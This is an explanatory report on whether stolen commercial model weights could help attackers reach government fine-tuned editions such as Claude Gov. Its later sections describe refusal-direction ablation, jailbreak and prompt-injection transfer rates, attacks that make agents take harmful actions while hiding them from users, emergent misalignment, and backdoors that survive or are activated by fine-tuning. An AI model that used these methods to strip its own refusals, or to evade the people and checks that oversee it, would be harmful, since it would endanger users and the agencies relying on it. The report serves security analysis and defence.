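| Method | Fine-tuning, according to Anthropic's complaint | Undisclosed |
| Parent model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Amount of training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Training data | Undisclosed, apart from the role of customer feedback | Undisclosed |
| Update schedule | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claimed improvements | Fewer refusals, defence documents, languages, cybersecurity data | None specified |
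| Customers | National security agencies, unnamed in the announcement | Undisclosed |

OpenAI may have built models like Claude Gov, it may have sold very few custom models of any kind, or it may have supplied one to a customer that doesn't want this known.

### How a fine-tune is made

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. The vendor copies the weights θ of an existing model, which becomes the parent.
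2. Its staff collect examples of what the new model should do, each made up of a request x and a good answer y. For Claude Gov, a request might contain a report with classification markings, and the answer might be an accurate summary.
3. A computer works out how low a probability the current model gives to the good answers. Over N examples, the average is the loss, L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).
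4. The computer moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L is the slope of the loss for each weight, and η is the step size, often around one hundred-thousandth.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 on fresh batches of examples, hundreds or thousands of times. Many vendors then add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
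6. The staff test the result, checking that the model has learned the new work without losing older skills. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as all its other models.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, θ, and adjusts them in small steps, so the total change, δ, is usually small compared with θ. The fine-tuned model's weights are θ + δ.

Engineers can make the change smaller still by training an add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard technique. Most of a model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. For example, a matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for W consists of two smaller matrices, B with 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with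 16 rows and 10,000 columns. The model calculates with W + BA in place of W. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

Training changes only A and B. Each has 160,000 numbers, so together they have 320,000, or 0.32 per cent of the 100 million in W. For a square matrix with n rows, the share at rank r is 2r/n, so for W it would be 0.02 per cent at rank 1 and 1.28 per cent at rank 64.

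Fine-tuning can work well with very few trained weights. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by training 4.7 million numbers, less than 0.003% as many. On the three tasks they tried, this worked about as well as retraining every weight, or better. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab reported that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets, but fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter could store. Teaching a model a rare language from a large body of text might exceed an adapter's capacity, but teaching it to accept documents marked Secret almost certainly wouldn't.

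Vendors often merge the adapter into the main weights, because a single file is simpler and faster to run. Each number in the merged matrix is then

W′ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ + Bᵢ₁A₁ⱼ + Bᵢ₂A₂ⱼ + … + Bᵢ₁₆A₁₆ⱼ

The sixteen added terms almost never cancel out exactly, so nearly all of the 100 million numbers shift slightly, even though training set only 320,000 numbers. Rounding undoes some of these shifts when the engineers save the file. In one common 16-bit format, it removes a shift of less than about 0.2 per cent of a weight. The merged file has a completely different hash from the parent's, but it has the same layers in the same order, the same vocabulary and almost the same values throughout.

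If the ratio in the example held for a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, an unmerged adapter would take up about 2.6 gigabytes, compared with 800 for the main weights. A thief who already had the parent model would need to steal only the adapter to have the custom model as well. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it used adapters for Claude Gov.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

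Researchers have compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning, though only in open models much smaller than the ones governments buy. Their results suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the original model had already learned.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham, Haklay and colleagues, 2024) compared a Llama model with 7 billion weights to several fine-tuned versions, including some trained on arithmetic, on a task that required remembering which object was in which box. The versions trained on arithmetic did much better than the original model, but they relied on roughly the same internal circuit, which had become better at passing along the position of the right box.

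*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the chat models trained from them. Factual knowledge stayed in the same places in the network. The paper also examined directions, which are consistent patterns in the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after training, so a tool built on the base model also worked on the chat model. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version had little effect on the chat model.

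Anthropic says it changed refusal behavior in Claude Gov, too. If large commercial models behave like the small ones in these studies, a stolen copy of the parent model would be a good guide to what Claude Gov knows but a poorer guide to what it refuses. The comparison is imperfect because turning a base model into a chatbot takes far more training than adjusting a finished chatbot for analysts.

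Changing what a model refuses may require only a small change to its weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing one direction from a model's calculations stopped it from refusing most harmful requests and reduced its general ability only a little. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless requests. Editing the weights once, without any training, had the same effect as removing the direction. Anthropic would have wanted a more selective change, so that the model reads secret material readily but still declines, for example, to help build a biological weapon. That takes more care than deleting a direction, but it may not take a much larger change to the weights.

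A small δ does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. A vendor that trains a model to refuse less in one area therefore has to check its behaviour in others. A thief who studied only the parent model could not foresee such side effects.

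Someone who had the weights of both Claude Gov and its commercial parent might be able to infer which subjects and document types Anthropic trained it on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues measured how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's internal calculations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, using models of 1 to 32 billion weights. When they amplified the difference, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in both form and content. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace. An agency therefore has reason to worry about the security of the custom weights themselves.

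### When a custom model is not close to the public one

All of this assumes light fine-tuning of a model that the thief also has. The assumption could fail in several ways.

Heavy further training can make a model differ substantially from its parent. Meta built Code Llama, a programming model, by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code (Rozière, Gehring, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). That is a quarter of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2. If Anthropic put a comparable effort into the languages that intelligence agencies need, Claude Gov would share its parent's architecture and much of its knowledge, but an outsider could not assume that the two had much else in common.

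A customer can also pay for a separate model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-weight model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch on more than 700 billion tokens, about half of them financial text. A government could commission the equivalent, but it would cost far more than fine-tuning and would probably produce a weaker general model. Anthropic described Claude Gov in court as "fine-tuned", which rules out training from scratch for that model. OpenAI has said nothing comparable about its custom models.

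The most likely failure is that a thief has the wrong version. A Claude Gov model based on a commercial release from early 2025 would be closely related to that release. How closely it was related to Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, would depend on whether Anthropic had pretrained a new model from scratch in between. If it had, the two models would share methods and probably some data, but their weights would have no more in common than those of any two separately trained models.

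Subtracting the public model's weights from the government model's would show how the two are related. An adapter would leave a difference of very low rank in each weight matrix. Light training of all the weights would leave a small difference spread over many directions. If the models came from separate training runs, the difference would be about as large as the weights themselves, and weights in the same position would be almost uncorrelated. Anthropic could run this comparison in an afternoon, as could a government contractor with both versions, but outsiders cannot.

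### Which models run on classified systems

Claude Gov is not the only model on classified networks, and it isn't clear whether ordinary Claude models run there too. The accreditation table on Anthropic's page for government customers includes classified use for "Gov models in Amazon Bedrock" and excludes it for "Claude in Amazon Bedrock". But further down the page, the company says Claude is available through Bedrock in AWS's Secret region and Top Secret regions.

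The two statements are compatible if "Claude" in the second loosely includes Claude Gov. That is the most natural reading, because the table is meant to distinguish the products and the later answer is general. Elsewhere on the same page, however, Anthropic advertises its API with authorisations "up to FedRAMP High and IL6" and lists the Gov models as a separate item. Taken literally, that would mean that ordinary Claude models run on systems that hold Secret data.

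In September 2026 Anthropic's Teresa Carlson expected Mythos and Opus to come to classified networks. According to FedScoop, she also wanted all the company's tools to be available to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Anthropic installs the standard Mythos on a classified network, anyone who has stolen the weights of Fable, the matching public model, has the weights in use there. Fine-tuning Mythos first would put it in the same position as Claude Gov.

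Something like this may already have happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the defence department that intercepts foreign communications. In early June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the agency was using a Mythos model for hacking operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency's staff had lost that access. The reports don't establish which network the model ran on or whether the engineers had modified it. If they hadn't, the NSA was using the same weights that businesses rented as Fable 5.

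Other vendors have mostly brought models to classified networks under commercial names. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 in its classified clouds in January 2026. Two months later, Anthropic told the court that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Both can be true, because the department does not necessarily use every model a cloud host offers. Emil Michael has also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

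| Model | Where it runs | Are its weights custom? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions | Yes, fine-tuned |
| Ordinary Claude models | Unclear on AWS; Claude for Government is in pilot | Anthropic supplies Claude for Government with commercial models |
| Mythos 5 | NSA, on an unnamed network | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's classified clouds | Microsoft has mentioned no changes |
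| ChatGPT, newer versions | Maven, Palantir's platform for military data | Undisclosed |
| Grok | Maven | Undisclosed |

Press reports can suggest more customising than the evidence supports. Vincent calls the models on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal "government-tuned", but neither she nor the officials she quotes describe any tuning. One official told her that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours of work on government systems, because GenAI.mil has no API access, can't build agents and doesn't connect to an inbox. These are limits of the application, which new weights wouldn't fix.

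### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

The department began removing Claude after the dispute over permitted uses. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its services for at most six months. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. But Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

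A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is simple to take one model out and install another. Rebuilding everything that depends on the old one is harder. Prompts that engineers have refined for Claude may work badly with GPT, and software built to read answers in a certain format may fail when the format changes. Much of what made Claude useful to the military was therefore outside the model, and fine-tuning a replacement would not recreate it.

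Palantir's work, including Maven, moved first. Michael told reporters in September that it had moved "months ago", and that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He gave no measurements, and he was defending his own decision during a lawsuit. After the appeals court's ruling later that month, the department had no immediate legal reason to stop the move.

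In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). This fits Michael's plan to finish the change by the end of September. Sankar would know about Maven at first hand, but he was speaking as a contractor and would know less about systems that Palantir doesn't run. Small teams, or other suppliers' software with the model built in, could have kept using Claude longer without his knowledge.

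Intelligence agencies outside the defence department, such as the CIA, could keep their Claude Gov models after the phase-out, because the designation still in force doesn't bind them. None has said publicly whether it is doing so. According to Anthropic, defence contractors may also still use Claude for work outside their defence contracts.

The department has replaced Claude Gov, which Anthropic says it fine-tuned, with versions of ChatGPT and Grok whose makers have not disclosed whether they fine-tuned them. If the versions on Maven are the commercial ones, anyone who stole the commercial models' weights would have an exact copy of what the military now uses. Stealing the weights of the public Claude would probably not have given a thief an exact copy of Claude Gov.

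## How well attacks transfer between related models

Someone who stole a commercial model's weights could use them to develop attacks on a fine-tuned edition such as Claude Gov if the attacks transfer, meaning that they work on both models. Researchers have measured transfer between many pairs of models, from a model and its own fine-tunes to models from rival companies.

Researchers have studied both jailbreaks, which get a model to do something it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which reach it through planted text. Experiments on fine-tuned models have mostly used jailbreaks, while the largest recent comparisons of commercial models used prompt injections, so the two sets of results mostly concern different kinds of attack.

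### What the weights give an attacker

A customer trying to make a commercial model misbehave can only send requests and read the answers. Each attempt costs money and leaves a record with the vendor, and the customer learns almost nothing from a refusal about how close the attempt came to working. Someone who has the model's weights can test attacks in private and compute the exact probability of any answer.

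Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the answer an attacker wants, and a slight change to the input raises that chance to one in a million. A customer would see a refusal both times, but someone with the model's weights would see the thousandfold improvement and could keep working from the changed input.

An attacker with the weights can also work out which changes to the input are worth trying, while one without them has to guess. Training holds the text fixed and computes how the loss would change with each weight. The attacker can use the same arithmetic to hold the weights θ fixed and compute how log p(y | x; θ), the log-probability of the wanted answer y, would change with each part of the input x.

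The advantage is large in practice. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used slopes of this kind to build images that would jailbreak open models that accept pictures as well as text. They attacked 30 models one at a time and jailbroke each within 500 steps of adjustment. Models whose language part had been through safety training took about as long to jailbreak as the others.

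An attacker who can't get the target model's weights may use a different model's weights instead. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) described this approach for classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers, finds inputs that mislead the substitute, and tries them on the target. With 800 queries to each service, this made Amazon's classifier wrong 96 per cent of the time and Google's 89 per cent. Modern language models are far more complicated, but a thief who had stolen a related model would be using the same approach with a much better substitute.

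### From a model to its fine-tunes

The first studies of fine-tunes also concerned image classifiers. In transfer learning, a developer copies most layers of a published "teacher" model and trains a few new ones on top to make a "student". In 2018 Wang and others showed how to attack a student through its teacher. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) describes the general idea, which is to alter an image until the model's internal calculations resemble those for a different image. A student with the teacher's layers can then confuse the two.

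*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) reports that the attacks in three early studies of this type needed the teacher's weights but not the student's. It names considerably changing the layers inherited from the teacher as the most effective defence. Light fine-tuning of a language model, by contrast, leaves most of what the model inherited in place.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the theft of a commercial model that has a fine-tuned government edition. They took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights that already refused harmful requests, and made 40 fine-tunes by training each model on five data sets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics. The simulated attacker had the original model's weights but could not see the fine-tunes or send them requests.

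The fine-tuning had not weakened the models' refusals, since both originals and fine-tunes still refused almost every plainly worded harmful request. Tan and colleagues then built attacks for 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as transferred only if it worked on both models:

transfer rate = (attacks that succeed on the original and on the fine-tune) / (all attacks tried)

| Original model | Standard attack, built on the fine-tune itself | Standard attack, built on the original | Tan and colleagues' method, built on the original |
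|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

Each figure is an average over five fine-tunes. When transferred from the original model, the standard attack kept between a third and a little over half of the success it had when the researchers ran it directly on the fine-tune. Their own method, designed for transfer, was more successful when transferred from the original model than the standard attack was with full access to the fine-tune.

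Some attacks in the table that failed on the fine-tuned models had also failed on the original, so those failures don't show a lack of transfer. The new method succeeded on 87 per cent of requests against the original Llama 2 7B and on 69.6 per cent against both it and its fine-tunes, so about a fifth of the successes did not transfer. The share that did not transfer was also about a fifth for Llama 3 8B, and about a tenth for DeepSeek.

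These results come from the method's inventors, who had good reason to tune it well. They chose two of its settings by trying values on one of the 40 fine-tunes, which may inflate the results slightly. But the other published attacks they tried also transferred to some degree. One that was built on the original DeepSeek model worked on that model's fine-tunes 78.6 per cent of the time.

Attacks on a fine-tuned model usually transferred best when they were built on the original it came from, though with the new method many built on an unrelated model still worked more than 60 per cent of the time. The standard attack depended much more on using the matching original. One version, which Tan and colleagues built on Llama 2 7B and its close relative Vicuna, succeeded on 40.2 per cent of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B but only 0.6 per cent of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B. A thief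 with the wrong size of a model could therefore build an attack that works well on it but almost never on the target.

Image attacks transfer less readily to fine-tunes than text attacks do. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built images on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with about 2 and 7 billion weights, and tested them on fine-tunes. Ordinary image attacks rarely transferred, but images designed to tolerate small changes in the weights succeeded more than 86.5 per cent of the time, even on models fine-tuned specifically for safety.

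That figure probably overstates the harm. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer opened with a set phrase of agreement and contained no refusal wording, and a model can do that without providing anything dangerous. On a separate test with prompts chosen to draw out offensive text, about half of the answers were toxic.

### Between versions and siblings

Schaeffer and colleagues tested transfer across more than 40 models that accept images. An image that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on any other, even when the two shared the same image-processing part or the same language part. An image built against eight assorted models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

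Researchers found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. They tested four models that started from the same components, including the random starting numbers in the part that connects vision to language, and trained on overlapping data. They built an image to attack one model and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers for how harmful and useful they were. The image raised the other three models' scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model it was built against.

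The researchers used the same method to test how an attack weakens as a model is trained further. They built an image against a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions that had gone through the data up to three times. The image's effect shrank with each extra round of training. On the last version, the score was about 40 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent with no attack.

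Attacks transferred much better when they were built against eight close relatives of the target instead of one. When Schaeffer and colleagues built an image against eight models that each differed from the target in a single detail of training, it worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was a target trained in two stages instead of one, on which nothing worked. If commercial models behave similarly, a thief with several successive versions of a model would be better able to attack an unseen version than a thief with only the latest.

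Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered an explanation for the difference between images and text. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the lists of numbers it computes from that input. Suppose a simple model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation and w a set of final weights. A second model can compute exactly the same answers with different internal numbers:

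φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, so that w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x)

where Q is any invertible matrix. A misleading input does the same damage to both models, because their answers are the same for every input. But a change δ to the internal numbers shifts the first model's answer by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which may be quite different. If Q is a random rotation of H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model has on average about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second, and it is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. With H = 4,096, a common width for a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1.2 per cent.

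Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the true input of models like Schaeffer's, while an image acts more like a direct change to the model's internal numbers. Their experiments fit this. They built text attacks against pairs of models from a set of 16 that accept images, then tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and there was some sign that attacks transferred better between models with the same language part. Attacks on internal numbers transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

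This makes text attacks more promising for a thief whose target is only a distant relative of the stolen model. Fine-tuning seems to preserve much of a model's internal arrangement, so image attacks and others that depend on a model's internals might still work on a close relative.

Two large public contests provide evidence on commercial models from the same company, though nobody outside the companies knows how those models' weights are related. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models that could use software tools. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. Shared training data and methods could explain this as well as shared weights.

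The second contest tested prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant reading an email that contains malicious instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

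Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. An attack often failed even on the model where it had first worked, because models generate text partly at random. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee that an attack will work on a given try, and it is fairer to compare the other transfer rates with half than with 100 per cent.

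A newer version was sometimes much harder to attack. The collection of attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from new weights and how much from any extra training against attacks.

### Between unrelated models

In the same rerun, how well attacks transferred between different companies' models depended less on the company than on how hard the source model was to fool.

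| Model on which the attack first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44 to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12 to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1 to 5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks tend to transfer from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. Attacks that beat Sonnet were the only ones from another model that worked on Opus more than 10 per cent of the time, which is modest evidence that relatedness matters among the strongest models. Some of this transfer is probably an artefact of the contest, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

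Someone who stole a well-defended model might therefore get attacks that work on many other companies' products too. But Opus's row rests on only 44 attacks, all written by hand by people without access to the weights. The contest therefore doesn't show how well attacks transfer when an attacker has used a frontier model's weights to develop them.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict transfer by trying 10,329 jailbreaks on 20 open models. The models came from three families and had between 500 million and 70 billion weights, which gave 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure how similar two models were, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others whose representations in that model were most similar. The similarity score is the number of prompt pairs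 on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which are closer to commercial models.

An attacker can also make a model more similar to its target. In three experiments, Angell and colleagues trained one company's open model on another model's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. The similarity score rose in all three, for instance from 0.28 to 0.42 when they trained a Qwen model on answers from Google's Gemma 2. Jailbreaks built on the retrained model worked better on the target than those built on the original.

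Attackers can get part of the way to a useful substitute without stealing weights, by buying enough answers from a commercial model and training their own model on them. Some vendors' filters against distillation make this harder. A distilled copy also only approximates its target, while stolen weights give the attacker the model itself.

The skill of attacking may transfer better than any particular attack. *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) describes a language model trained to write prompt injections against a single frontier model. The paper reports that this attacker also succeeded against frontier models it had not been trained on, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. A generic fixed text scored zero in most of the comparisons and 3.6 per cent in another. Training such an attacker takes an enormous number of attempts, which someone with stolen weights could make in private.

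An attack can work even on a model that has almost nothing in common with the original. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak written for a Llama model with 70 billion weights that also worked on OPT-125m, which has 125 million. This is weak evidence about government models, since a tiny model may have few safeguards to defeat. The paper focuses on using transfer in the other direction, by running a small model first to warn that a request may be a jailbreak.

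### Backdoors and hidden traits

A backdoor is a planted response to a secret trigger, such as an unusual phrase, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. Planting one requires altering the weights or the training data, so someone who only copies the weights can't do it. But if a saboteur got into a vendor's training process, a backdoor planted in the commercial model might carry over to a government version fine-tuned from it.

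Some backdoors survive extensive later training. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which harmless fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks had little or no effect on them. Survival varies with the backdoor's design. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with long triggers kept working after several rounds of renewed safety training, while those with short triggers had almost disappeared after the first round.

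Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that stay hidden in a base model until a user fine-tunes it on their own harmless data. Tests of the commercial model wouldn't reveal such a backdoor, so a department would have to test the fine-tuned version separately.

Harmless-looking data can also carry traits from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, even though the numbers never mention cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

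Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model picked up the teacher's trait only when the two shared a starting point. The result therefore applies to models built from the same base. If a vendor used its commercial model to write training data for a government model with the same base, the government model could inherit quirks that nobody could find by reading the data.

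It is unclear how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, a vendor that fine-tuned all the weights would face less risk from the effect.

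In Angell and colleagues' experiments, weaknesses became more alike even across unrelated model families, because the student models trained on meaningful answers, from which any model can learn. This doesn't contradict the need for a shared starting point in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, where the student models trained only on numbers.

### What strengthens or weakens transfer

More training after the split usually weakens transfer, though the studies disagree about how much. Schaeffer and colleagues' image attacks faded after a few extra passes through the data, but Tan and colleagues found that their text attacks worked about equally well however long they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and whatever step size they used. Gupta and colleagues' distinction between inputs and internal numbers may explain some of this disagreement. Also, none of Tan's fine-tunes involved nearly as much training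 as separates Code Llama from Llama 2.

As expected, fine-tuning with a small add-on file left models slightly more exposed than training all the weights did. The transfer rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher on seven of Tan's eight models and the same on the other. Rounding the weights to fewer digits moved the rate up or down by at most 6 points, so an attacker gains or loses little if the host compresses the model.

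Further safety training reduced transfer without stopping it. When Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, the rate fell by 5 to 13 points but stayed above 50 per cent for every model. Three more targeted defences cut it by 3 to 22 points. One trains a model on examples of refusals, another trains it to recognise harmful intentions, and the third trains it to disrupt unsafe internal patterns. *Climbing the Hill* likewise found that SecOPD, which trains a model specifically to resist prompt injection, remained vulnerable.

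The most effective defence in Tan's tests was their own, in which the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the original model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its answers. This cut transfer to the resulting fine-tunes from between 67 and 89 per cent to between 18 and 31 per cent. Gupta and colleagues proved that a text attack works equally well on two models that give identical answers, so the protection must come from the fine-tuning, which must change the rearranged model differently from the original. Nobody has shown that the defence works for frontier models, or against someone who steals the rearranged weights.

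Changing the input format had modest effects on transfer. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with two layouts for instructions and answers, and the transfer rates were 69 and 73 per cent. Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to the text around a request cut transfer by only 2 to 5 points. A government system prompt that only tells the model to be careful would probably not stop an attack rehearsed on the public version, though a prompt that changes the task or the tools might.

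An attack's format can matter more when the attack is transferred between different companies' models. In the prompt injection contest, attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning were the most successful kind overall. In the rerun they worked 27 per cent of the time, slightly less than the best kinds, at about 30 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because different models expect their reasoning in different formats.

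### How far the results apply to government editions

None of these experiments tested a government edition. The fine-tuning studies are the most relevant, but they used open models much smaller than the commercial models agencies buy. Tan and colleagues included two Llama models with 70 billion weights, on which their method succeeded 52 to 64 per cent of the time. They fine-tuned those two only with add-on files and warn that the result may not hold for large models that have been fully fine-tuned.

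The two recent fine-tuning studies of language and image models tested whether jailbreaks transfer to fine-tunes, but jailbreaks are less relevant here than prompt injections. A thief who wants dangerous instructions can get them from the stolen copy without jailbreaking an agency's model. To harm the agency, the thief would have to make its model leak a document or take a wrong action, usually through prompt injection. Prompt injections might transfer better or worse than jailbreaks.

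Published success rates also depend on how many attempts the researchers allowed. Angell and colleagues took ten answers from the model for each jailbreak and recorded the most harmful, so a jailbreak that usually fails could still count as a success. In the first contest, most models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and in close to 100 per cent after ten. An attacker with one chance to slip a document past an agency should expect a success rate closer to the single-attack figure.

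The prompt injection contest's figures may also be too high because participants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the model had to take. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. An outsider attacking a government system would seldom know the agency's prompts, tools or documents.

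## Does a theft of public weights carry over to government deployments?

Stealing a commercial model's weights would help someone attack an agency only if five premises hold:

1. The agency runs the stolen weights, or a model closely derived from them.
2. The weights let the thief find weaknesses that ordinary users couldn't.
3. Those weaknesses survive in the version the agency runs.
4. The thief can get text to that model.
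5. The defences around the model don't stop the attack.

The case for each premise varies between editions, and the argument starts from a theft that nobody has publicly confirmed.

### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier lab's weights up to December 2025, and no AI company or government had publicly confirmed one by early December 2026.

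The American research organisation RAND (2024) knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. These were Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, and a Mistral model the following year. Neither leak involved a break-in at the lab. Meta was already sharing Llama's weights with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the Mistral model.

As far as anyone has disclosed, no intruder has taken a frontier lab's weights, though some have got close. In 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that no algorithms or training data are believed to have leaked. The following year the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.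 In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took login secrets, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", but doesn't mention weights.

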